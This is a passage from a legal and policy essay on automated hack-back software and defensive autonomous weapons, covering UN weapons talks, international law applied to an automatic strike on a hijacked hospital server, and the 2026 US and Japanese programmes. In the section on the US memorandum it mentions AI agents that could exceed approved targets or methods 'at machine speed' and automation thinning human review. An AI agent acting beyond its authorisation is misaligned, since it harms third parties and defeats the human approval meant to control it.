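Judging the action by location gives the opposite answer. The action is offensive because its effect occurs in another country, on a computer the ministry doesn't own. Aspen Digital's taxonomy uses this test, and its advantage is that software can usually determine whether a machine belongs to its own network. But the test works poorly for jamming. A jammer almost always acts on someone else's receiver, so even a fighter confusing the radar of an incoming missile would count as offensive. The Pentagon avoids this result by measuring "local"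 from whatever the weapon protects, so defending a bomber over a foreign capital still counts as local defence.

Classifying a counterattack by its type of effect gives different answers depending on where the line is drawn. Crashing the server is offensive if blocking counts as defence and disruption as offence. The Pentagon's rule for jammers separates non-lethal force without physical impact from everything else, and by that distinction the crash would fall in the more leniently treated category. That might change if the server turned out to run hospital equipment, which the software may be unable to detect.

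The ministry can defend the action because of its purpose and timing, while the country where the server stands can object because of where it took place, and both would be describing the event correctly. The rule that authorises the software has to specify which test applies, because the software cannot determine that itself.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

The best reason to keep it is that a threat already present limits what a defensive system can do. Suppose three servers attack the ministry for 20 minutes. Software that may act only against machines that are currently attacking can hit only those three, and it has to stop when they do. Software designed to find and disable a hacking group's servers has no such limit on time or number of targets. It could keep searching for months, and nobody would have reviewed the decision to disable each new server it found.

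Limiting a system to responding to attacks also makes it easier to test, because testers can concentrate on the conditions that trigger it. It makes the system less threatening to an opponent, who can avoid a response by not attacking. Two countries could both run such systems for years, and neither would fire first if the systems made no mistakes.

Defensive systems make mistakes, which is the best argument against relying on the distinction between defense and attack. A defensive system responds to what it detects, and if that isn't a real threat, the response is an unprovoked attack to the person it hits. In the MonsterMind example, the number of alarms set the limit, and most alarms were false. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was defending itself against a missile that didn't exist.

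Opponents can also fake the threat. And a missile strike can happen even when both sides are acting defensively, as the F-16 pilot and the Patriot battery were near Najaf.

A force can stretch the idea of defense further by moving the thing it is protecting. Suppose it flies a drone close to a foreign radar, the radar tracks the drone, and a supervised weapon destroys the radar to save the drone. As worded, the 2023 exemption seems to cover a weapon built for this job, because the drone is a deployed uncrewed vehicle and the radar is equipment. The radar's operators would reasonably say that the drone approached them. The exemption removes only the senior review, so commanders would still need to follow the laws of war and their rules of engagement. But that review would have been the natural place to raise this scenario before the weapon was built.

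A rule can keep some of the value of the distinction between defensive and offensive systems by stating limits directly. It can require current evidence of an attack, restrict the area and the kinds of target, set a time after which the system must stop, and cap the number of engagements. Meeting those conditions keeps a system fairly well contained whatever its owners call it, and a system that fails to meet them is dangerous even if its purpose is defensive. The word "defensive" is still useful for deciding whether to build a system, but it is too vague for software to use as a condition for acting.

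### What the UN talks cover

Diplomats at the United Nations have been drafting limits of this kind under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty through which states restrict particular weapons. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has done most of the drafting. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from that December, proposes that states limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that an autonomous weapon can carry out by itself, with no exception for defence.

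The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator carrying out those tasks. A system still fits this description if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, so a Harpy would fit. A system that only damages or destroys objects can also count.

The draft never mentions cyber operations or jamming, so whether it covers them depends on what counts as a weapon. A government could argue that software that destroys a power station's controls is a weapon because it destroys an object. Jammers are harder to include because they usually interrupt equipment without damaging it, and the draft's examples of non-lethal use are damage, destruction and injury. A government that wanted to include them could argue that they still select and engage targets. The draft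 also leaves open the option of excluding certain types of system later.

One of its measures would greatly affect jammers that learn, if they were included. States should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A jammer would probably comply if it found a better way to disrupt an approved radar, but probably not if it added a new kind of signal to its list of targets. The French company Thales wants to draw a similar line.

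The experts revised the wording before adopting their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the date their chair later gave in a United Nations transcript. Shortly before the adoption, the chair said for the record that the group understood the description to depend on what a system can do, and that it had declined to adopt proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. A government therefore couldn't exclude a weapon from the description just by calling it defensive.

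The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class and the system chooses which objects within it to engage, the description still applies. This closely matches the Pentagon's distinction between a specific group and a general class.

Not every government wanted the limits to restrict defensive functions. Türkiye said that it understood one of the measures on human control to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a person had already authorised. It also said that references to human control should not mean constant, direct control of a weapon. This concern is reasonable, because a missile defence that had to wait for approval of every shot would often be useless. But Türkiye's reading would also allow automatic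 self-protection of the kind that failed over Kuwait in 2003.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An earlier draft contained that restriction on objects, but the July 2026 version did not. The ICRC reasons that an object that is a target only because of how it is being used can become civilian again before the weapon strikes. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service.

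A hijacked server resembles the bus more than the radar. It matters to the defender only while the attacker is using it, and it may be doing only a clinic's ordinary work by the time a counterattack arrives. If states applied the ICRC's restriction to software, it would rule out automatic counterattacks on relays but still allow many strikes on military radars.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, left the scope open. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that the conference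 had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately. Anews mentions no decision on cyber operations or jamming, so governments that want either included will probably have to argue for it over the next two years.

Cybersecurity has its own UN process, much as it has its own channels at the Pentagon. Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity* describes two thematic groups, one for general issues and one for helping countries build their capabilities. Both are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Automatic hack-back could come up in the general group. Unless either this process or the negotiations over autonomous weapons take it on, diplomats in each can treat it as a matter for the other.

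## International law applied to an automatic hack-back

Suppose a security agency in state A runs software to protect the national electricity grid. One evening, attackers working for state B begin opening circuit breakers and cutting off power to a city. They send their commands through a hijacked server at a hospital in state C. Neither the hospital nor C's government knows about the hijacking. A's software detects the attack, traces it to the server and disables the server within seconds, without any official's approval. The attack stops, at least for that night, but the hospital can't open its patient records until morning.

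No treaty deals specifically with automatic hack-backs, so lawyers have to apply general rules. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, observe that lawyers have mostly debated cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately. They add that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons left out cyber because its drafters were short of time and wanted to avoid complicating a difficult subject. The best-known guide is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), in which a group of experts set out how they thought existing law governs cyber operations. It isn't binding, and it barely covers autonomy.

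### What A has done to C

A needs a legal justification only if disabling the server broke a rule. The most likely breach is of C's sovereignty, its authority over its own territory. Haataja reports that a growing number of states think a cyber operation can violate sovereignty, though they disagree about how serious its effects must be. France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems is enough. New Zealand disagrees, and the United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, takes no side but cites the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen for a middle position, in which the answer depends on the domain and on states' practical needs. On the more common view, disabling a hospital server for a night would probably violate C's sovereignty.

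The hack-back could also be an unlawful use of force if its effects resembled those of a conventional attack, for example if patients died because doctors couldn't see their records. A can break either rule without meaning to. But the ban on intervening in another state's affairs covers only attempts to coerce a government, and A wasn't trying to make C do anything.

International law can excuse such a breach as self-defence, as a countermeasure or under the plea of necessity. Retorsion, the fourth ground, covers only acts that are already lawful.

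### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* reports that the Tallinn experts agreed on the clear cases: an operation that kills several people or does significant physical damage is an armed attack, while stealing data or briefly interrupting a non-essential service is not.

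A blackout may be a borderline case. Some states require injury or physical damage for an armed attack, France also counts considerable economic damage, and the United States says that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. When Stroppa wrote, no government had publicly called any cyber operation an armed attack.

A's software can count the substations that have gone offline, but it can't determine from the network whether the power will be off for ten minutes or ten days, or whether anyone has died. Stroppa concludes that programmers cannot encode the threshold, because scale and effects are matters of judgement. This is slightly overstated, since A's government could adopt its own rule, such as the loss of power to 500,000 people for an hour. But the software would then have to wait an hour or predict whether the outage would last that long, and other states might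 reject the rule. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, warns that a mistake about where the legal threshold lies is no excuse.

Force must also be necessary. O'Meara (2025) explains in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that a state may not use force if other measures would reliably stop the attack. If the grid operator can block the hospital's address or take the breakers offline, A has no right to disable the server by force. Software can handle this part of the test fairly well, because it can try the block first and check whether the commands stop.

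The choice of target would be much harder to justify. O'Meara argues that defensive force must be aimed at the source of the armed attack and at military targets connected with it. The hospital's server isn't military and doesn't belong to B, and C does not become the attacker just because B's hackers routed their commands through its territory. Some states would let a victim act against non-state attackers in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to stop them. France rejects this doctrine for cyber operations. Even its supporters would struggle to apply it here, because nobody had asked C to do anything and a telephone call to the hospital might have been enough to stop the attack.

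Finally, the response must be proportionate, which in self-defence means using no more force than it takes to end the attack. A doesn't have to reply in kind or match the damage exactly. Margulies suggests that if B had wrecked machinery at one of A's defence plants, A could strike several of B's, but destroying B's whole power grid would be excessive. O'Meara also counts harm to civilians and to other states. Disabling one server to end a blackout could harm civilians if the server also holds the records of patients in surgery, and A can't tell that from an internet address alone. O'Meara sensibly advises defenders to keep their first response limited until they understand the full threat, but an automatic counterattack is designed to act before anyone does.

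The software might find B's malware in the grid before B uses it. Several states accept a right to act against an imminent armed attack, but planting malware gives B the ability to attack without showing that B has decided to. The software could also delete the malware, and Haataja points out that this option would make it very hard to show that force was necessary.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that one state commits against another to make the other state stop a wrongful act or repair the harm. Countermeasures don't require an armed attack, so a state can use them against many more hostile cyber operations than it can answer in self-defence. A countermeasure must not itself amount to a use of force.

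A can't justify the strike on the hospital this way, because C has done nothing wrong. C would be at fault if it had knowingly let attackers use its territory, but it didn't know. Saying that the countermeasure was really directed at B wouldn't help A either. Schmitt considers a similar case, in which a countermeasure against one state spreads and permanently disables equipment in another. The first state's wrongdoing excuses only the harm to that state.

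A would have a better case if the server had been in B and belonged to B's government. Even then, A's software would have to establish that B was legally responsible. If the attackers were a private group, that would depend on whether they acted on B's instructions or under its direction or control. The evidence might be an intercepted order or a payment, neither of which appears in network traffic. Margulies warns that software trained on past analyses may blame whoever those analyses blamed most often. If it has learned to associate attacks with Iran, for example, it may fail to recognize one from China or a criminal group.

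Proportionality has a different meaning here. The response must be commensurate with the injury that A has suffered, taking into account how serious the wrongful act was. The leading example is an air transport dispute that went to arbitration in 1978. France had refused to let an American airline switch passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris, and the United States responded by threatening to stop Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal found the threat not clearly disproportionate and said such judgements could at best be approximate. Margulies infers that victims deserve some leeway, which would make the test easier for software to meet, but the software would still need some estimate of the harm on both sides.

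A countermeasure should also be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Programmers can easily design software to crash a server rather than wipe it, but restarting the server doesn't undo all the harm. Margulies gives the example of investors who lose money because a flood of traffic cuts them off from the stock market. A restart also wouldn't undo the harm to a patient whose operation the hospital had to postpone.

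Before acting, A must normally call on B to stop, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. Scholars disagree about how much the exception for urgent cases allows. Stroppa thinks that urgency removes only the duty to announce the countermeasure, so A must still demand that B stop. On that view, an instant response would usually be unlawful. Schmitt emphasises that states which have addressed the issue strongly oppose a duty to give notice where it would spoil the operation or reveal secret capabilities. In Schmitt's view, a hack-back without notice might be lawful if A could convincingly explain why it had to act at once. Schmitt's example is an attack on critical infrastructure that A can stop only by using a previously unknown flaw in B's systems.

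A might try to solve the problem with a standing public warning that its grid will hack back automatically. That probably wouldn't be enough, because A wouldn't be asking B to stop a particular act, and urgent countermeasures depend on the circumstances of each case.

The conditions are also hard to satisfy together. Suppose A's software is right 90% of the time about each of four conditions: that B is responsible, that B broke the law, that the response is proportionate, and that there is no time to give notice. If the errors are independent, the software will be right about all four only 66% of the time. Margulies cites an article by Gary Corn and Jensen for the view that the law of countermeasures burdens victims too heavily, and agrees that the notice rule needs to be flexible. Relaxing that rule would remove the fourth condition, but it would raise the figure only to 73%.

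### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity suits the case better than the other two grounds. It lets a state break an obligation, even to an innocent country, if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. This plea is separate from the requirement that force in self-defence be necessary. A doesn't have to show that B was responsible or even know who the attackers were, so the relay causes much less difficulty.

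A could plausibly argue that keeping a city's lights on is an essential interest. Schmitt notes, however, that the interest must be in serious danger, and an attack on important infrastructure doesn't always endanger it. An intruder who can shut down a region's power in winter poses a grave peril, but one who only reads the grid operator's e-mail does not. Software that monitors the grid could learn to tell these cases apart reasonably well. It would also have to establish that no other remedy, including blocking the traffic, would work.

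The plea fails if the act seriously harms an essential interest of the other state, and public health is surely one. A might well succeed if the hospital used the server only to publish the canteen menu, but would probably fail if doctors needed it to run intensive care. A's software could receive identical traffic and take the same action in both cases, yet the action would be lawful in only one.

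A also loses the plea if it contributed to the danger. If the grid operator had ignored warnings about the flaw for a year, C could argue that A had created its own emergency. A's lawyers could check this before A switches the software on, but the answer might change later.

France says that invoking necessity is a political decision that a government must make case by case, which seems to rule out delegating it to software. It also says that only peaceful acts qualify. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules on state responsibility, left open whether necessity can justify force. Its rules also leave open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must compensate the other state for its losses, so the hospital might have a claim even if A had acted lawfully.

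### Retorsion

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling diplomats or cutting off voluntary aid. In computer networks, it includes blocking another country's traffic, slowing an attack, observing intruders with decoys and sending them warnings. A state using retorsion doesn't need to identify the responsible state, prove a wrongful act or meet a proportionality test. Stroppa therefore thinks software may be able to carry out retorsion by itself.

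To stay within the law, the software mainly needs to avoid unlawful effects on other people's systems. Blocking the hospital server at A's own border would easily meet that requirement. Tracing the attack back and collecting evidence would probably meet it too, because few states currently regard that as a violation of sovereignty. Disabling the server would not, except perhaps under the British view that sovereignty is not a rule a state can violate.

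Stroppa suggests that software could go a little further and gain access to an adversary's network without using that access, leaving officials to decide what to do next. This isn't clearly lawful, since France and Iran hold that any unauthorised entry violates international law.

### Responsibility and honest mistakes

A can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that software chose the target. Schmitt calls the supposed lack of intent a "red herring", because people programmed the system and decided to use it. The acts of a state's security agency are the state's acts, however the agency carries them out. A might not be responsible for the strike if a private power company had installed the software on its own initiative, but it would be if the company had acted on the government's instructions.

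Suppose A honestly believed the server belonged to B's armed forces. The Tallinn experts thought a reasonable mistake of fact could excuse force used in self-defence, because a state that fails to respond to an armed attack may suffer terrible harm. The International Court of Justice seemed to take the opposite view in a 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. The International Law Commission says a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. Most of the Tallinn experts agreed, although some would have excused an honest and reasonable error.

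Schmitt argues against excusing mistakes unless the rule requires intent. Reparations are due only for a wrongful act, so if A's mistake made the act lawful, the hospital would bear the cost of an error it had no part in. Schmitt adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more reasonable it is to make that state bear the risk. This is persuasive, and having to pay reparations would also give A a financial reason to test its software properly.

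Even under the more forgiving view, it is unclear what counts as a reasonable mistake by a machine. Software has no beliefs to examine, so a court would probably look at what A's officials knew when they deployed it. If their tests had shown error rates like those in the MonsterMind example, where most counterattacks hit people who had taken no part in any attack, the officials would struggle to argue that a later mistake was reasonable.

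### The same strike in wartime

Suppose instead that A and B have been at war for months when the attack on the grid begins. Each of A's strikes must now comply with the law of armed conflict, and the limits on self-defence still apply to the war as a whole. C is neutral, so A must normally keep its operations out of C's territory. A may act there if C fails to stop B from using that territory for the war, but C still doesn't know about the server. The law of armed conflict would protect the hospital even if it were in B, where neutrality would not apply.

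The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. A civilian server can become one if the enemy uses it for military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. The software would have to establish that both conditions were still met when it acted, because the attackers might already have switched to another server.

Hospitals have additional protection. They lose it only if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy outside their medical role, and only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time to comply where appropriate. Lawyers could dispute whether a secret hijacking counts as such use, given that the staff had done nothing. Disabling the server automatically within seconds, without a warning, would be very hard to reconcile with the warning requirement.

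In wartime, proportionality has a third meaning, which is that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target, choosing the least harmful method and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Software can do some of this. It could look up who owns an address, crash a system rather than delete its data, and stop if it finds medical records, although it would have to enter the server to look for them.

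Margulies considers the risk of wrongly attacking civilians less pressing for cyber operations than for lethal weapons, because cyber operations don't target people directly. That is true of most of them, but Margulies acknowledges that a cyberattack on a hospital or a traffic system could still injure many people.

### When an operation counts as an "attack"

The detailed rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A state therefore can't avoid these rules by calling its hack-back defensive.

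The harder issue is whether disabling a computer is an act of violence. The Tallinn Manual's definition of a cyber attack, which Stroppa quotes, covers cyber operations reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Foreseeable indirect effects count, so if A should expect patients to die when the server goes down, the operation is an attack even though it leaves the server undamaged.

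Lawyers disagree about whether a hack-back counts as an attack if the server stops working for a night and nobody is hurt. Israel's government said in 2020 that an attack requires expected death, injury or physical damage. Most of the Tallinn experts also counted a loss of function if repairing it meant replacing physical parts, and some would have gone further. France said in 2019 that an operation is an attack if the targeted equipment can no longer provide its service, even temporarily. The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts operations designed to disable a computer or network as attacks.

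Under Israel's view, A could crash thousands of civilian computers without carrying out an "attack", as long as it expected no physical harm. France's view would protect civilians better, but it would also bring minor disruptions under rules that governments wrote with bombs in mind. Experts also disagree about deleting data, because many of them don't regard data as an object that someone can damage. Civilians would still have some protection, because armed forces must take constant care to spare them in all military operations and must respect hospitals even in operations that aren't attacks.

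Armed forces call jamming "electronic attack", but the Red Cross has noted that lawyers have not traditionally treated the jamming of radio communications as an attack in the legal sense. Jamming a military radar for ten minutes damages nothing, whereas firing a missile that homes in on the radar is an attack under any interpretation. If A expected its jamming to make an airliner crash, it would be planning an attack, because people would die.

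Taken literally, the French test would cover both a server that crashes for ten minutes and a radar jammed for ten minutes, because both temporarily stop providing their service. Armies would then have to apply the full rules on attacks to a great deal of routine jamming. The test's supporters could reply that a jammer interferes with a signal and leaves the equipment itself working. That technical difference is real, but it matters little to a pilot who has lost satellite navigation.

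### Judging beforehand or on the spot

Haataja argues that automatic hack-backs raise harder legal questions than planned cyberattacks, because people can assess a planned operation's effects beforehand. The example of a planned attack is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at a plant in Natanz without anyone directing it. Its designers knew exactly what equipment the plant used and programmed the worm to act only on that configuration. It spread to computers in other countries but caused no effects there.

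Lawyers could therefore have examined Stuxnet's expected effects before its release and identified the legal problem. Their review wouldn't have made it lawful, since legal commentators generally think it amounted to a use of force. When A's software responds to the attack on the grid, nobody has assessed that particular server, and the legal judgement has to be made in seconds. Haataja adds that planned operations lose some of the advantage of advance review if they use AI that works out its own method, because their effects become harder to predict.

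Haataja accepts that an automatic hack-back could be lawful self-defence if the software could establish that B was responsible for an armed attack, and if the response was necessary and proportionate. Haataja recommends thorough testing and built-in limits, such as having the software erase itself after a set period.

Margulies is more willing to let machines respond, using a power grid as the example. If a state launches an all-out attack on another's grid, the victim may have no time to check whether its firewalls have worked or whether milder measures would persuade the attacker to stop. Margulies would let the victim test its defences and milder options before any attack, find out which attacks they cannot stop, and set the software to use force only against those. But if the victim had only found suspicious e-mails sent to power plant staff, it would have time to search its network,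 and immediate force would be unlawful.

Margulies would allow states some leeway on proportionality but require them to take feasible precautions in return. They should map an opponent's networks in advance, have more than one program or sensor check the decision, help repair the damage, and regularly review how the software performs. Margulies acknowledges that some of these requirements reflect where the law is heading rather than what it is now.

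These precautions would only partly help the hospital. A could have mapped B's networks for years without learning about a server in C that the attackers hijacked that morning. A second program might have recognised the hospital's address and stopped the strike. If it didn't, prompt advice on restoring the server could have shortened the outage. Margulies also accepts that unintended effects on a third state's networks can be an unlawful use of force, even when the original act was lawful self-defence.

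Schmitt takes a position between the two. He argues that nothing in the law bars autonomous countermeasures, and that software could lawfully act on the plea of necessity if its programmers were careful enough, but that the state remains responsible for any resulting breach. Stroppa is the most sceptical and considers only retorsion safe, because machines lack the necessary awareness and judgement.

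The AI models of 2026 can weigh the seriousness of an injury or draft an argument about proportionality, so Stroppa's claim that programmers can't encode qualitative judgements is out of date. But however well a model reasons, the traffic reaching A's grid doesn't show who ordered the attack or what the hospital uses its server for.

An automatic response is therefore easiest to justify against a server that A's officials and lawyers have already studied and approved as a target. The software then has to recognise the attack, try to block it and confirm that the server is still the same machine before striking back. A person would have to decide about an unfamiliar server like the hospital's.

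## Laws that require approval before a counterattack: the United States and Japan

In the second half of 2026, the United States and Japan each created an official way to break into and disable computers that attackers use, including computers abroad. Both require someone to approve an operation before it starts. The American programme hires private companies to act against foreign criminals, while the Japanese law gives the power to the police and armed forces.

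Neither country relaxed its general ban on hacking. KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) notes that American anti-hacking laws are unchanged. Jxck's *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026), an engineer's guide to the Japanese law, says the same of Japan's ban on unauthorised access. Instead, each government decides who may do something that would otherwise be a crime, and when.

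### How the American programme works

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, which President Trump signed on 12 August 2026, orders the Justice and Homeland Security departments to set up a programme for cyber operations against criminal groups. Once a company has passed vetting and signed a contract with one of the departments, it can propose operations to the National Coordination Center, the federal body that runs the programme. An operation can secretly collect information from a criminal group's computers, or disrupt or destroy the computers and their data.

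The idea for an operation can come from a company's customers. For example, a bank that keeps suffering ransomware attacks could give its records of them to a participating company, which could then propose disabling the server behind the attacks. Public agencies can pass on threats in the same way. Companies can therefore make the initial selection of targets, so KMUW's description of the targets as government-selected is accurate only for the final decision.

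The public text sets no standard of proof for a target. It requires officials to write templates for identifying targets and a framework for making sure that operations hit only foreign criminal groups, in line with a classified annex. Its one rule about evidence makes approval easier, because officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly run by one unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. The rule applies to groups, so it doesn't help officials tell whether a server used by a gang belongs to a clinic.

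Each department appoints a director. The two directors must consult each other, review every "cyber operations package" and give the company written approval and instructions before it acts. Their procedures must also include checks with the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments, so that a company doesn't disable a server that American intelligence is monitoring.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, point out that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone more senior could approve such an operation. The word "likely" is also open to interpretation, since the directors might be able to approve an operation with a 10%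 chance of killing a patient. If a company comes to believe that an approved operation may have such a result, it must notify the Center immediately. The memorandum doesn't expressly require the company to stop, though the detailed procedures might.

The departments may require each company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. The bond alone is a weak deterrent. If cutting corners on an operation would earn a company an extra $200,000 and carried a 5% risk of losing a $1 million bond, the expected loss would be only $50,000. The risk of being dropped from the programme, which reviews every company at least once a year, would probably deter companies more.

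A company that finds it has exceeded its approval must stop, limit what it does with any information it shouldn't have collected, and notify the Center, which tells the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples are all American, such as hitting a computer in the United States by mistake, but the duty seems to cover hitting a foreign clinic outside the approved targets as well. The duty doesn't apply if the clinic's server was an approved target, because the company then hasn't exceeded its approval. The memorandum also doesn't require anyone to inform the clinic or repair its server.

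### What the memorandum allows software to do

The memorandum's only sentence on automation directs the Center to use it to "streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", within the law and the memorandum's other requirements. Those requirements include written approval from the directors, so software could draft a package or check it for conflicts with other operations, but could not approve it.

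The sentence applies to the Center, and the memorandum neither permits nor forbids companies to use AI agents in an approved operation. Lawyers expect some companies to use them. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) warns that such agents could exceed the approved limits and expose a company to penalties "at machine speed". Those limits might include targets, methods, duration or effects, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations*. The same article cites a federal appeals court's preliminary ruling that, under the main anti-hacking law, an AI agent's access counts as its user's rather than its developer's. By that reasoning, the company running the agent would be responsible if the agent broke into a system without approval.

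Automation could also weaken the approval itself. If software drafted 50 packages a day, directors who spent eight hours reviewing them would have less than ten minutes for each. They would have to rely heavily on the evidence the software included.

### Where the programme stands

The procedures were due on 11 October. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still filling the leading posts and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies. Neither the procedures nor a first operation seems to have become public by early December, although some of this work may be secret.

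The directors must send the White House a status report by 8 February 2027. One of its recipients is the national cyber director. Sean Cairncross, who held that post until November, had said the administration did not aim to enlist companies to conduct offensive operations, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in until the Senate votes on a successor.

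### A licence to hack back or a government contract

Lawyers describe the programme in opposite ways. The law firm Cooley titled its summary *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Another firm's alert, Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime*, says the memorandum "does not authorize private-sector 'hack back' activity".

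They disagree mostly about what counts as a hack-back. Cooley applies the term when a private company breaks into an attacker's computer on a victim's behalf, while the other firm considers who makes the decision, which here is the government. Cooper and Chertoff also see the programme as closer to defence contracting. They expect most participants to be defence contractors and specialist hacking firms, with victims supplying information.

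The contracting label matters legally because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A company might be covered only if it is truly working for such an agency, which is one reason the memorandum stresses government control so often. Cooper and Chertoff add that no court has directly decided whether the exemption covers private companies.

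The programme goes further than hacking back in one respect, because a company can act against a criminal group that isn't attacking anyone at the time. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in August 2025 that would come closer to a true licence. According to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, it would let the president issue letters of marque, which once authorised private ships to capture enemy vessels. Congress had not acted on the bill by March 2026.

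### The case for using private companies

The strongest argument for the plan to use private hackers is the amount of cybercrime. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to it in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. Government hackers are busy with hostile states, and CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* argues that some large companies have intelligence as good as a government's. Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, calls the plan "surprisingly measured" in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*.

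Supporters also think the courts are too slow. In Mondaq's *Private Sector Hackers*, the law firm Steptoe doubts that judges can approve operations quickly enough or have the technical knowledge to do it well. It cites the 2020 action against the Trickbot network, but that example also shows that the old system could work, since a court-approved takedown and a parallel military operation eliminated 94% of the network's servers.

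CSIS worries that the new approval process could also be slow. Criminal gangs and governments overlap so much, especially in Russia, that separating them can take months of intelligence work, and the chance to act may pass. The memorandum's presumption that a group is independent of any government reduces this delay but increases the risk of hitting a group that a government protects. The memorandum excludes only groups that belong to a government or are wholly run by one, so a gang that takes some of its orders from Russian intelligence could be a target. CSIS overstates this restriction when it writes that the memorandum forbids action against state-associated groups.

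Steptoe warns that operations against such gangs could provoke hostile states, whose retaliation might also hit companies uninvolved in the programme. Another common objection is that private hackers may disrupt police investigations. The directors' checks with other agencies should help prevent this if the agencies share what they are doing.

It is less clear that companies would be good at the job. Arthur Tellis, a former Pentagon staffer, told KMUW that companies would probably be better at surveillance than at disrupting criminals. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* argues that attribution is still too unreliable. Much may depend on the payment terms, because if the government pays for each server disabled, companies will have a reason to propose doubtful targets.

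### Who pays when the machine was innocent

Suppose a participating company disables a clinic's hijacked server and the clinic loses $3 million. If the company forfeits its $1 million bond, the money goes to the American government. To recover its losses, the clinic would have to find out who disabled the server and then sue.

Crowell & Moring sees no protection for companies against such a suit. But Cooper and Chertoff explain that courts have given government contractors immunity from some claims when they followed the government's instructions. In a recent decision, Fluor v. Hencely, the Supreme Court denied that immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise.

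The clinic's chances of compensation may therefore depend on who made the mistake. If the company went beyond its approval, the clinic has a reasonable claim. If the directors approved the clinic's server as a target because they thought it belonged to criminals, the company may be immune because it followed the rules. The clinic could then bear the whole loss, since it couldn't sue the government under the memorandum, which by its own terms creates no enforceable rights.

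CSIS wants Congress to give companies blanket legal protection for the first year. This would probably attract more companies, and it is fair to protect a company that acts in good faith on a government order. But unless Congress also set up a compensation fund, the clinic would lose its claim even against a careless company. A company that doesn't have to pay for mistakes also has less reason to check a server closely before proposing it.

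### Japan's active cyber defence

Japan's parliament passed two acts on what it calls active cyber defence in May 2025. One lets the government share information with companies and collect communications data, and the other amends the laws on the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military. Support for a more active approach had grown after several attacks, including ransomware at the port of Nagoya in 2023.

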